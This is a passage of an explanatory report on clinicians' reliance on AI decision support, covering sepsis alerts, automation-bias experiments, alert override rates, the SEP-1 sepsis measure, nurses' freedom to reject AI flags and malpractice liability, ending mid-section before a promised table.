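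Hospitals also add their own steps, which the people who receive the alerts may not see. Many silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC per score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later alert for real deterioration. A nurse who receives no alert during those hours has no reason to suspect that one was suppressed.

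Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a stay if the patient's blood count has not come back, because they vary too much. At the University of Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and before their blood count came back, so they had no dependable score before they became ill. At Emory the figure was about 10 percent. The difference may be due to how fast each hospital draws and processes blood. Staff who have not been told about this limit cannot tell whether a patient with no alert in the first hour has been assessed as low risk or does not yet have a dependable score.

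## How often do clinicians accept a recommendation that is wrong?

A clinician who cannot see how a score was calculated can still reject it if it conflicts with her own assessment of the patient. Researchers test how often clinicians do this by giving them deliberately incorrect advice. In one experiment, intensive care physicians let through fewer than one in five dangerous recommendations. In another, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect ones. The results differ partly because the tasks were different and partly because the researchers counted differently.

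Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the tool did not flag. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Most of the experiments below concern commission errors. On omission errors, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when software missed a cancer.

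### Counting changes of mind

The most informative experiments record, for each case, the advice and the clinician's judgement before and after seeing it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, call a change between the two judgements decision switching. Clinicians can switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and a study that reports only one direction doesn't show the full effect of the advice.

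In an invented example, radiologists make 200 X-ray readings, each time deciding only whether a bone is broken. The software gives the right answer in 140 readings and the wrong answer in 60.

| | First judgement right | First judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (140) | 100, all stay right | 40, of which 24 change to right |
| Advice wrong (60) | 40, of which 10 change to wrong | 20, all stay wrong |

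The radiologists were right in 140 of 200 readings (70 percent) before the advice and in 154 (77 percent) after it. The software helped overall, since 24 readings changed from wrong to right and 10 changed from right to wrong.

The clinicians accepted wrong advice 50, 25 or 5 percent of the time, depending on the denominator, and all three figures are defensible. Their final judgement matched the wrong advice in 30 of 60 readings (50 percent), but in 20 of those 30 they had already made the same mistake on their own. In the 40 readings where they were right at first and the software contradicted them, they gave way in 10 (25 percent). Those 10 harmful changes were 5 percent of all 200 readings.

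Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used two measures that avoid this confusion. They asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions and answer questionnaires on matters such as how readily they trust technology. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a clinician switched to the software's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the software was right. In the invented example it is 24 of 40, or 60 percent. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right at first and the software was wrong. Here it is 30 of 40, or 75 percent. Good judgement requires both figures to be high, since a clinician who always follows the software scores 100 percent on the first measure and 0 on the second, and one who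 always ignores it scores the reverse.

Many studies don't record the clinician's judgement before showing the recommendation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the wrong suggestion. That count also includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the suggestion.

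Doses need a different measure, because a doctor can follow the advice partly. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) measured the advice's influence by dividing the change in the dose by the difference between the first dose and the advised one. If a doctor first chooses 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the software advises 300 and she settles on 150, the influence is 50/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

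### Wrong suggestions on scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 20 percent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the very experienced 46 percent. The radiologists never graded images without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway. Neighbouring grades are easy to confuse, but the drop in accuracy is too large and too consistent for such confusion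 to explain most of it.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marks suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Some of the marks were false, for instance on a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a vessel branches off. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the most experienced. Even without the software, readers were suspicious in more than a third of these readings. The false marks made suspicion much more common among inexperienced readers, though with 30 readings in each group the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

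Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians when they believe it came from a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed chest X-rays to 265 physicians, of whom 138 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician saw eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as AI, but wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. About 28 percent of the radiologists and 42 percent of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong. Part of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a confident second opinion.

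Rainey and colleagues tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones using a real model and its actual mistakes. The model had done well on its original test images, but on X-rays of arms and hands from a hospital it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Its output generally made participants more accurate, but not when the model was wrong, and not when students were looking at an X-ray that showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the model fell over the session. Jabbour and colleagues also found that a deliberately biased model made clinicians less accurate. A later section covers that experiment with the evidence on explanations.

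### Wrong diagnoses and dangerous doses

Clinicians might find it harder to reject a fluent paragraph from a language model than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, and in none for the other half.

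The physicians who received error-free advice scored about 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored about 73 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Those given flawed advice scored lower despite 20 hours of training. Because the other group received good advice, the trial can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done with no advice.

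Nurses carry out much of what a CDSS recommends, yet few experiments include them. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment with 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and a recommendation, and the recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones (112 of 680).

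After every case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and they gained or lost points accordingly. The recommendations were wrong more often than right, yet even with this feedback the participants accepted half of the wrong ones. Before they saw the feedback, they rated their trust about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong recommendations than for right ones, but lower trust did not reliably lead them to reject the advice.

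The 50 percent figure may be slightly low, because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. If all 50 concerned incorrect recommendations, the acceptance rate among the answers given would be nearly 54 percent. More importantly, the researchers did not ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the recommendation. Some may not have had one, since nurses do not usually diagnose patients from a written paragraph. The panel company also did not check participants' licences. The study is good evidence that people with some clinical training accept plausible mistakes, but weaker evidence of how often nurses at the bedside give up a correct judgement.

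The intensive care experiment had a very different result. Festor and colleagues put 38 physicians, one at a time, in a mock ward at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended and chose again. Four recommendations were safe and two were dangerous. One of the dangerous ones was a steep increase in the vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

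The researchers then asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians would have stopped 83 percent of the dangerous doses and let through about 13 of 76. The study's abstract gives 92 percent because it also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably catch most of those, but no senior doctor reviewed them in the study.

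Afterwards the "nurse" tried up to three times to talk the physician into accepting one of the dangerous recommendations. Only two physicians, both junior, gave in. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the physicians and showed that they looked longer at the AI screen when its advice was dangerous, but did not spend more time checking the monitor or the chart. They seem to have recognised the dose as wrong from what they already knew.

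This is the best evidence that clinicians catch bad advice, and it applies to extreme errors. The researchers acknowledge that their cautious definition of an unsafe dose may have made the unsafe doses easier to spot. They also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients, and they set no time limit. Even so, the physicians would have stopped 29 percent of the safe doses. Few of those refusals can count as clear errors, because the physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely.

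### What happens in cancer care

No study has yet measured how often a wrong treatment recommendation changes a right decision in routine oncology. This is difficult to measure partly because there is often no agreed correct treatment to compare the recommendation with.

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) studied ARCliDS, a program that recommends how to change the radiation dose partway through treatment. Nine clinicians reviewed eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians reviewed nine past patients with liver cancer. They first chose a dose based on the scans and the treatment plan, then saw the program's recommendation with its estimates of tumour control and side effects, and chose again.

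The clinicians changed 57 percent of their lung decisions and 47 percent of their liver decisions, mostly in the direction of the advice. The further a clinician's first dose was from the program's, the more she tended to change it. These rates show that the program had a lot of influence, but they don't show whether the changes were mistakes, because each patient had actually received only one dose and no one can know how other doses would have turned out. For the same reason, Niraula and colleagues' statement that they found no evidence of overreliance is weak reassurance. The patients also came from the program's training data, so its predictions were probably better than they would be for new patients.

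Individual clinicians differed in ways that the averages don't show. Two of the nine who judged lung cases never changed a dose, although one of them gave the program the highest trust rating for every patient. The other wrote that she found it hard to have confidence in the recommendations because several major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose in lung cancer. Yet when she judged a liver patient, she cut the dose from 7 to 4 units per session after the program advised 4.2. By the measure that Festor and colleagues used, that is an influence of 3/2.8, or slightly more than complete adoption. But she wrote that it made sense to give less because the program's chart showed nearly the same chance of controlling the tumour at every dose. Counting changed decisions would classify this as deference, even though she had used the chart to reach her own conclusion.

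Blood cancer specialists face a related problem when a model disagrees with a clinical trial. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) gave 32 physicians 12 versions of an invented patient, a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, varying his fitness, kidney function, lung disease and genetic risk. The physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue". They first saw the results of an invented trial in which red controlled the disease for longer, with similar side effects. Next they saw an invented model's predictions for this patient, and then how the model's developers had trained and tested it.

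The physicians became more confident when the model agreed with the trial, but when the two disagreed, most moved towards the treatment the model favoured, often before reading about its quality. After reading that information, they rated the model as more reliable, but they largely could not describe the testing they had just read about.

Hussain and colleagues call this a tendency towards automation bias, and the timing of the switches supports them. Whether the physicians were wrong to switch depends on the version of the patient. In some versions, the man was too frail to have qualified for the trial, but the model had been trained on patients like him, so it was the better guide. About 40 percent of myeloma patients in registry studies would likewise not have qualified for the trials behind their drugs. In other versions, the physicians had much less reason to prefer the model, because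 the man fitted the trial exactly or had kidney disease that was absent from the model's training data. Physicians who switched before reading about the training could not have known whether the model was the better guide for their patient.

Other cancer studies have found that clinicians hardly respond to a model. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, physicians read about patients with advanced cancer and said whether they would recommend palliative care or a conversation about future care. Seeing a model's estimate of the patient's risk of death changed 0.7 percent of the palliative care recommendations and 1.3 percent of the recommendations for a conversation. Physicians already recommended both for almost all of the sickest patients, which left little to change. But they recommended palliative care in only 43 percent of cases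 with a good prognosis, and the estimates made no real difference there either. The estimates may have had so little effect because a risk estimate, unlike a suggested grade or dose, does not include a recommendation.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon correct first estimates at a rate of 7 percent.

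The closest thing to evidence from live oncology is a trial reported in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*. Software read scan reports and emailed physicians when a patient's cancer seemed to be progressing, so that they could consider a clinical trial. In 44 of 254 replies (17 percent), physicians disagreed with the software's prediction that treatment would soon change. Reviewers of those 44 cases found only one clear error by the model. In 27, the scans were ambiguous or the cancer was growing slowly, and the physician had judged it too early to act. Oncologists therefore do disagree with software, usually about how to interpret the facts. But they answered only 12 percent of the emails, so the replies cannot show how many wrong predictions went unchallenged.

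### What makes a clinician more likely to give way

Experience helps in some studies and not in others. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, though in mammography their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent. In the intensive care simulation, seniors stopped 83 percent of the dangerous doses and juniors stopped 79 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Juniors compensated by asking for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for seniors. Niraula and colleagues describe earlier work in which faulty advice on skin cancer misled clinicians at every level, and expert endoscopists were worse than beginners at telling good advice from bad. Experience probably protects clinicians only if they have learned from it to do the particular task well without help.

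Confidence also matters, though the evidence is indirect. Among the intensive care physicians, those most influenced by dangerous advice tended to be the ones who asked for help. Unsure doctors are more open to both good and bad advice, so doubt can lead them to make a mistake as well as correct one. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between how far physicians moved towards safe doses and how far they moved towards dangerous ones, measured as a share of the distance to the recommended dose.

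People defer more as advice becomes harder to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. This fits the contrast between an absurd dose, which a physician can reject at sight, and a mammogram grade, which she can check only by rereading the mammogram. The result is worrying for opaque scores, because clinicians can't inspect the reasoning behind them and can only examine the patient. However, Choudhury and colleagues found that participants trusted the recommendations less in cases they considered difficult. The two findings can both hold if people accept advice they distrust because they have nothing better, which is close to what that experiment showed.

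Time pressure is an obvious suspect. Reviews cited by van Zyl conclude that automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly. Rosbach and colleagues tested this directly by limiting the time pathologists had for some images. The limit did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. (Choudhury and colleagues also gave half of their participants a 45-second limit. Because that group read different cases, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of time.)

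The order in which people see correct and incorrect advice may also affect whether they accept it, but the evidence is mixed. Several of these experiments began with correct advice (ten images in a row in the mammography study), which could have taught participants to trust it. In Choudhury and colleagues' data, trust in one recommendation did carry over to the next. However, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* summarises research in which the order of right and wrong diagnostic suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones.

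### From the experiment to the ward

In most of these experiments, researchers made up the advice and included far more errors than a good imaging tool would make. A quarter of the advice was wrong in the chest X-ray study, a third in the intensive care simulation and just over half in the nurses' study. Illness was also often more common than it is in practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) built a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, to study how such a mix affects radiologists. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists found cancer in five or six of every 1,000 women.

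It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Clinicians who keep seeing errors have reason to be on guard, so they might accept a larger share of the wrong advice from a tool that is nearly always right. But they may also be more careful with a real patient than with a written case. Sepsis alerts are an exception to the usual complaint that experiments include too many errors, since roughly six in seven alerts were false in the hospital data described earlier, a higher share than in any of these experiments.

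The error rate also changes which mistake matters more. If a tool made 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians behaved like the participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study, they would accept 25 of the wrong recommendations and reject about 156 of the 950 right ones. Only about one rejection in seven would be justified. Real clinicians would probably adjust their behaviour to such an accurate tool, but the example shows why a low acceptance rate does not prove good judgement.

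Clinicians can lose the benefit of a good tool by relying on it too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians must have overlooked, rejected or never asked for a good deal of correct advice. But radiologists did benefit from AI support in the MASAI screening study, where they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The very high dismissal rates for routine alerts have causes other than underreliance, which the next section covers.

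None of the experiments with planted errors followed what happened to patients. The best evidence on that comes from an older and simpler technology, the automatic reading printed on an electrocardiogram. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, even though a doctor can check it by looking at the tracing, and in 10 percent it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. A quarter is well below the worst laboratory figures, but these were real patients taking drugs with serious risks.

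Most of the experiments also last an hour or less, and habits formed over months could matter more. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who routinely used AI to find growths during colonoscopy. They found a growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent when they later worked without it. Because the study compared two periods, something else may have changed in the meantime. If the doctors did lose skill, clinicians who rely on a tool gradually become less able to notice when it is wrong.

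The participants in all of these experiments were also free to reject the recommendation. Melissa Beebe says she needed permission to do that, had a protocol to follow and risked discipline, but the participants faced none of these constraints.

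## What makes refusing a recommendation costly?

Doctors override most drug warnings from hospital software, which is hard to reconcile with Melissa Beebe's account of an alert she did not feel free to reject. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts, a range still cited in a 2025 review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Recent figures for drug interaction warnings are no lower. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and reported a rate of 90 percent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed that has not been peer reviewed, reported a pooled rate of 80 percent, with individual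 studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent.

How much effort it takes to refuse a recommendation depends largely on whether it interrupts the clinician's own plan or starts someone else's. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, an alert appears, and she can dismiss it with one click and continue with the order. A sepsis flag starts a plan that somebody else wrote. A nurse who disagrees has to stop that plan, which can mean getting a doctor's approval, writing down a reason, or leaving a required step undone where a reviewer will later notice.

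### One click

At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, software produced 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications. On the wards, each order set off more than three alerts on average. Staff overrode 95 percent of all alerts, and for 38 percent nobody recorded a reason. Even when a doctor records a reason, it often reveals little about why they disagreed. The most common reasons in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed were stock phrases such as "Will monitor".

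Many of these dismissals are sensible. A doctor learns nothing new from a warning about two drugs that her patient has taken together for years. Others are dangerous. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often judged overrides inappropriate when they concerned drug allergies, where a mistake can lead to anaphylactic shock. Across the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3 percent to over 90 percent. Differences in the kinds of alert and the standards of judgement probably explain that range as much as differences between doctors do.

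The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians get so many excessive or irrelevant alerts that they stop engaging with any of them. This is plausible, but researchers have rarely tested it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, because if 90 of 100 alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 90 may have read every one carefully. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also point out that a clinician with alert fatigue would be expected to dismiss all types of alert at similar rates, but in one study the rates varied greatly by type.

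The timing of an alert also matters. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for another purpose and immediately getting alerts to update the patient's resuscitation status, when doing so "right then is not a priority". Other participants felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Hospitals could make alerts harder to dismiss, but the 2025 review of computerised alerts mentions a warning that was nearly a hard stop and delayed patients' treatment (a later section covers the trials).

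### Protocols and the SEP-1 measure

Hospitals have a reason to make sepsis flags harder to dismiss. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the public insurance programme for older people, grades hospitals on a set of treatment steps called SEP-1. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, list the steps. Staff must:

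- measure lactate;
- take blood cultures before giving antibiotics;
- give broad-spectrum antibiotics;
- give intravenous fluid if blood pressure is low or lactate is high;
- give drugs that raise blood pressure if shock persists;
- measure lactate again.

Each step has a deadline. The fluid dose is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient.

A case can fail if the hospital misses any required step. If a patient needed all six steps and a hospital completed each one 90 percent of the time, independently, it would pass only 53 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself six times). The actual average across hospitals is about 49 percent. CMS publishes the results and has begun to count them when it adjusts hospitals' payments.

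The measure covers only patients whose records carry a diagnosis of sepsis. Skipping a blood culture for one of these patients makes the case fail the measure, but a needless blood draw from someone who turns out not to have sepsis, like Beebe's patient, doesn't affect the score. The measure therefore gives hospitals a reason to require the same steps after every flag, and no reason to spare patients from false alarms. But SEP-1 does not require hospitals to do this. Its clock starts from findings in the patient's chart rather than from a software alert, so a hospital that ties treatment to an alert is following its own rule.

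Such a rule can work. In a programme that Nguyen and colleagues describe, five emergency departments combined automated monitoring with nurses who guided staff through the steps and specialists on call by video, and compliance rose from 68 to 78 percent. Whether higher compliance saves lives is less certain. Among Medicare patients matched on their characteristics, those whose care met SEP-1 were less likely to die within 30 days. But cases often fail the measure because the illness was unusual or began in hospital, and such patients may do worse even when care meets it. The grading is also unreliable. In a study of three hospitals, trained reviewers agreed on when sepsis had begun in only 36 percent of cases, so staff can miss a deadline whose starting point is disputed.

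The fluid requirement is the most disputed part of SEP-1, because a fixed dose can harm patients with weak hearts or failing kidneys. Trials that compared generous with restricted fluids found no difference in deaths, but most patients had already received about 30 millilitres per kilogram before they entered, so those trials provide little evidence about the opening dose. In a more recent trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and those patients needed organ support for less time. SEP-1 accepts a smaller dose if a doctor or another qualified prescriber records the reason, but a bedside nurse cannot make that exception.

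### The dialysis patient

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse whose case appeared in the first section, ran into this limit. He refused to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient with dangerously low blood pressure after a sepsis flag. The flag had appeared while he was still listening to the ambulance report. Before Hart had examined her, the charge nurse, who ran the shift, told him to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start the fluids.

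When he saw her dialysis catheter and objected to giving her fluid, the charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. The woman got dopamine instead only because a doctor overheard the argument and stepped in.

Hart could refuse to give the fluid, but he could not order the dopamine. The woman's blood pressure was so low that refusing without an alternative treatment would have left her in danger. He needed a prescriber to agree quickly, and he got one because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A nurse who objected more quietly, or while the doctor was in another room, would have had to choose between a treatment she thought harmful and no treatment.

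The evidence for the case is thin. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists only the Scientific American article as a source for it, and the article relies on Hart's memory of events a few years earlier. A hospital spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of staff. Hart's story is compatible with that policy, because a charge nurse with a full waiting room can treat the flag as an order even if the hospital's written policy leaves the decision to staff.

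Beebe's account involves the same dependence on a doctor. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, identifies the software at UC Davis as the Epic Sepsis Model and reports that nurses needed a doctor's approval to question its results. As the first section described, UC Davis disputes that its protocol was binding.

### Time and discipline

Getting a doctor's approval to refuse a recommendation takes time even when the doctor agrees at once. Suppose a blood draw takes a nurse 5 minutes, while paging the doctor, waiting for the call, explaining the objection and writing it up take 15. Complying then saves her 10 minutes even if she is sure the test is pointless, but the patient has to undergo the blood draw, face the bill and risk infection.

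A nurse loses some time evaluating an alert whether or not she follows it. Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser Permanente nurse who judges about half of his hospital's monitoring alerts to be false, told Scientific American that having to evaluate every one pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that the tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems rigorously. Mitchell and Kaiser may both be right, since a nurse can be free to decide what to do after evaluating a patient but still have to do the evaluation.

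The threat of discipline is harder to assess because nobody knows how often hospitals punish nurses for rejecting alerts. Scientific American reports no punishment in Hart's case, and UC Davis says it disciplines nurses only for blatant breaches of standards. But a nurse cannot know in advance how a manager will describe her decision if the patient then collapses. Even a nurse who is right 95 percent of the time when she rejects an alert will delay treatment for five patients with sepsis in every 100 rejections. She may have to explain those decisions alone, while few people will ask why she followed a false alert. Nurses may therefore comply out of fear of discipline even if it is rare.

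### Arguing against a number

A drug interaction warning normally names the two drugs and the danger, so a doctor can explain why it doesn't apply, perhaps because the patient stopped taking one of them last week or the dose is too small to matter. A nurse who disagrees with an unexplained sepsis score can describe her patient, but she can't show that the score is based on a mistake, because she doesn't know what went into it.

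Her own evidence may also be hard to put into words. Mitchell said that he can sometimes tell from looking at a patient that something is wrong although "it doesn't show in the labs, and it doesn't show on the monitor". Beebe mentioned the look or feel of a patient's skin. Such impressions may be excellent guides, but they are weak arguments in a phone call to a doctor who has a number on the screen. Hart's objection was unusually easy to make because he could point to a catheter.

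Knowing the inputs helped Beebe challenge the BioButton, a chest sensor that UC Davis tried on her unit. She said managers told nurses that the device could help with early detection of bleeding strokes, a particular danger for patients on her floor. She knew that it measured heart rate, temperature and breathing. Changes in those, she argued, come late in such a stroke, while the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty in rousing the patient, none of which the sensor could detect. A manager could check that objection with a neurologist, but she had no comparable way to challenge the sepsis alert.

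Raising a concern could hurt a nurse's reputation even when the argument was good. Beebe, who was also a union representative, asked for a formal discussion before the sensors arrived, as her contract allowed. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how fast they had to respond. She says that managers had few clear answers and that nurses who asked came across as resistant to technology.

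### What the union and the hospitals want

The broadest evidence on overriding is a National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 members in early 2024. Where hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent of nurses said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgement. Where hospitals used devices that assess wounds or pain from images and sound, 29 percent said they could not change the result. The 40 percent covers only nurses whose hospitals used such scores, though Healthcare Brew reported it as a share of all respondents.

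Nurses who cannot change a score may still be free to act against it. A hospital might sensibly prevent staff from editing a model's output so that it can later check the model's accuracy. The survey therefore probably overstates how many nurses had to follow a recommendation, but it does suggest that many hospitals gave nurses no place in the software to record disagreement.

Half of the respondents worked where software used patients' records to estimate how ill the patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69 percent said the estimate did not match their own assessment. The union has a clear interest in this issue because a low estimate means fewer nurses on the shift. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that the union is campaigning for federal limits on the number of patients per nurse. Its executive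 director, Bonnie Castillo, told the US Senate that hospitals were using AI to replace registered nurses with "lower cost staff following algorithmic instructions". The union also has a "Bill of Rights", set out by Hwang, which claims a right for nurses to override AI and to see the reasons for its output.

Hospitals also have an interest in staff following the software's recommendations. They have paid for the software, they save money if it replaces nursing hours, and they would rather not admit publicly that a protocol harmed someone. They also have a real medical case. Kaiser estimates that its Advance Alert system, which analyses patients' data every hour, saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media's coverage of a nurses' protest there. If that estimate is even roughly right, requiring staff to respond to each alert may be worth a good deal of wasted effort. Epic told Scientific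 American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its sepsis model.

Nurses surveyed outside the union were more positive about AI. McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI* reports on an American Nurses Foundation survey, also from 2024, in which 63 to 70 percent rated AI "very helpful" in each of eight uses. McKinsey consults for hospitals, so it has its own reasons to publish good news about AI. Even in this survey, nurses saw the most risk in diagnosis and clinical decision support, which 38 percent rated "very risky".

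### Malpractice in theory

Doctors seldom need permission to override a recommendation, but a patient can sue them if the decision goes badly. The central issue in most malpractice cases is whether the doctor gave standard care, meaning the care a competent colleague would have given. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who receive advice from software. It considers whether the advice matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

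| Advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's response | Injury? | Liable in theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Non-standard care | No | Follows | Yes | Yes |
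| Non-standard care | No | Rejects | No | No |

The doctor is liable in two of the eight rows, and in both she gave non-standard care and the patient was hurt. The software's recommendation does not affect her liability. A doctor worried only about lawsuits would therefore always give standard care, whatever the software recommended. On this theory, overriding a recommendation is legally risky only when the recommendation is for standard care.

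### How mock jurors judge an override

In the United States, jurors may have to decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, and they may not reason as the theory assumes. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the scenarios in the four rows that end in injury (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). In March 2020 they gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used a tool called Oncology-AI, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 milligrams every three weeks) or five times as much. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and in every version the patient came to harm. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The researchers excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension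 checks, but the results were similar with everyone included.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, and a higher rating means less blame.

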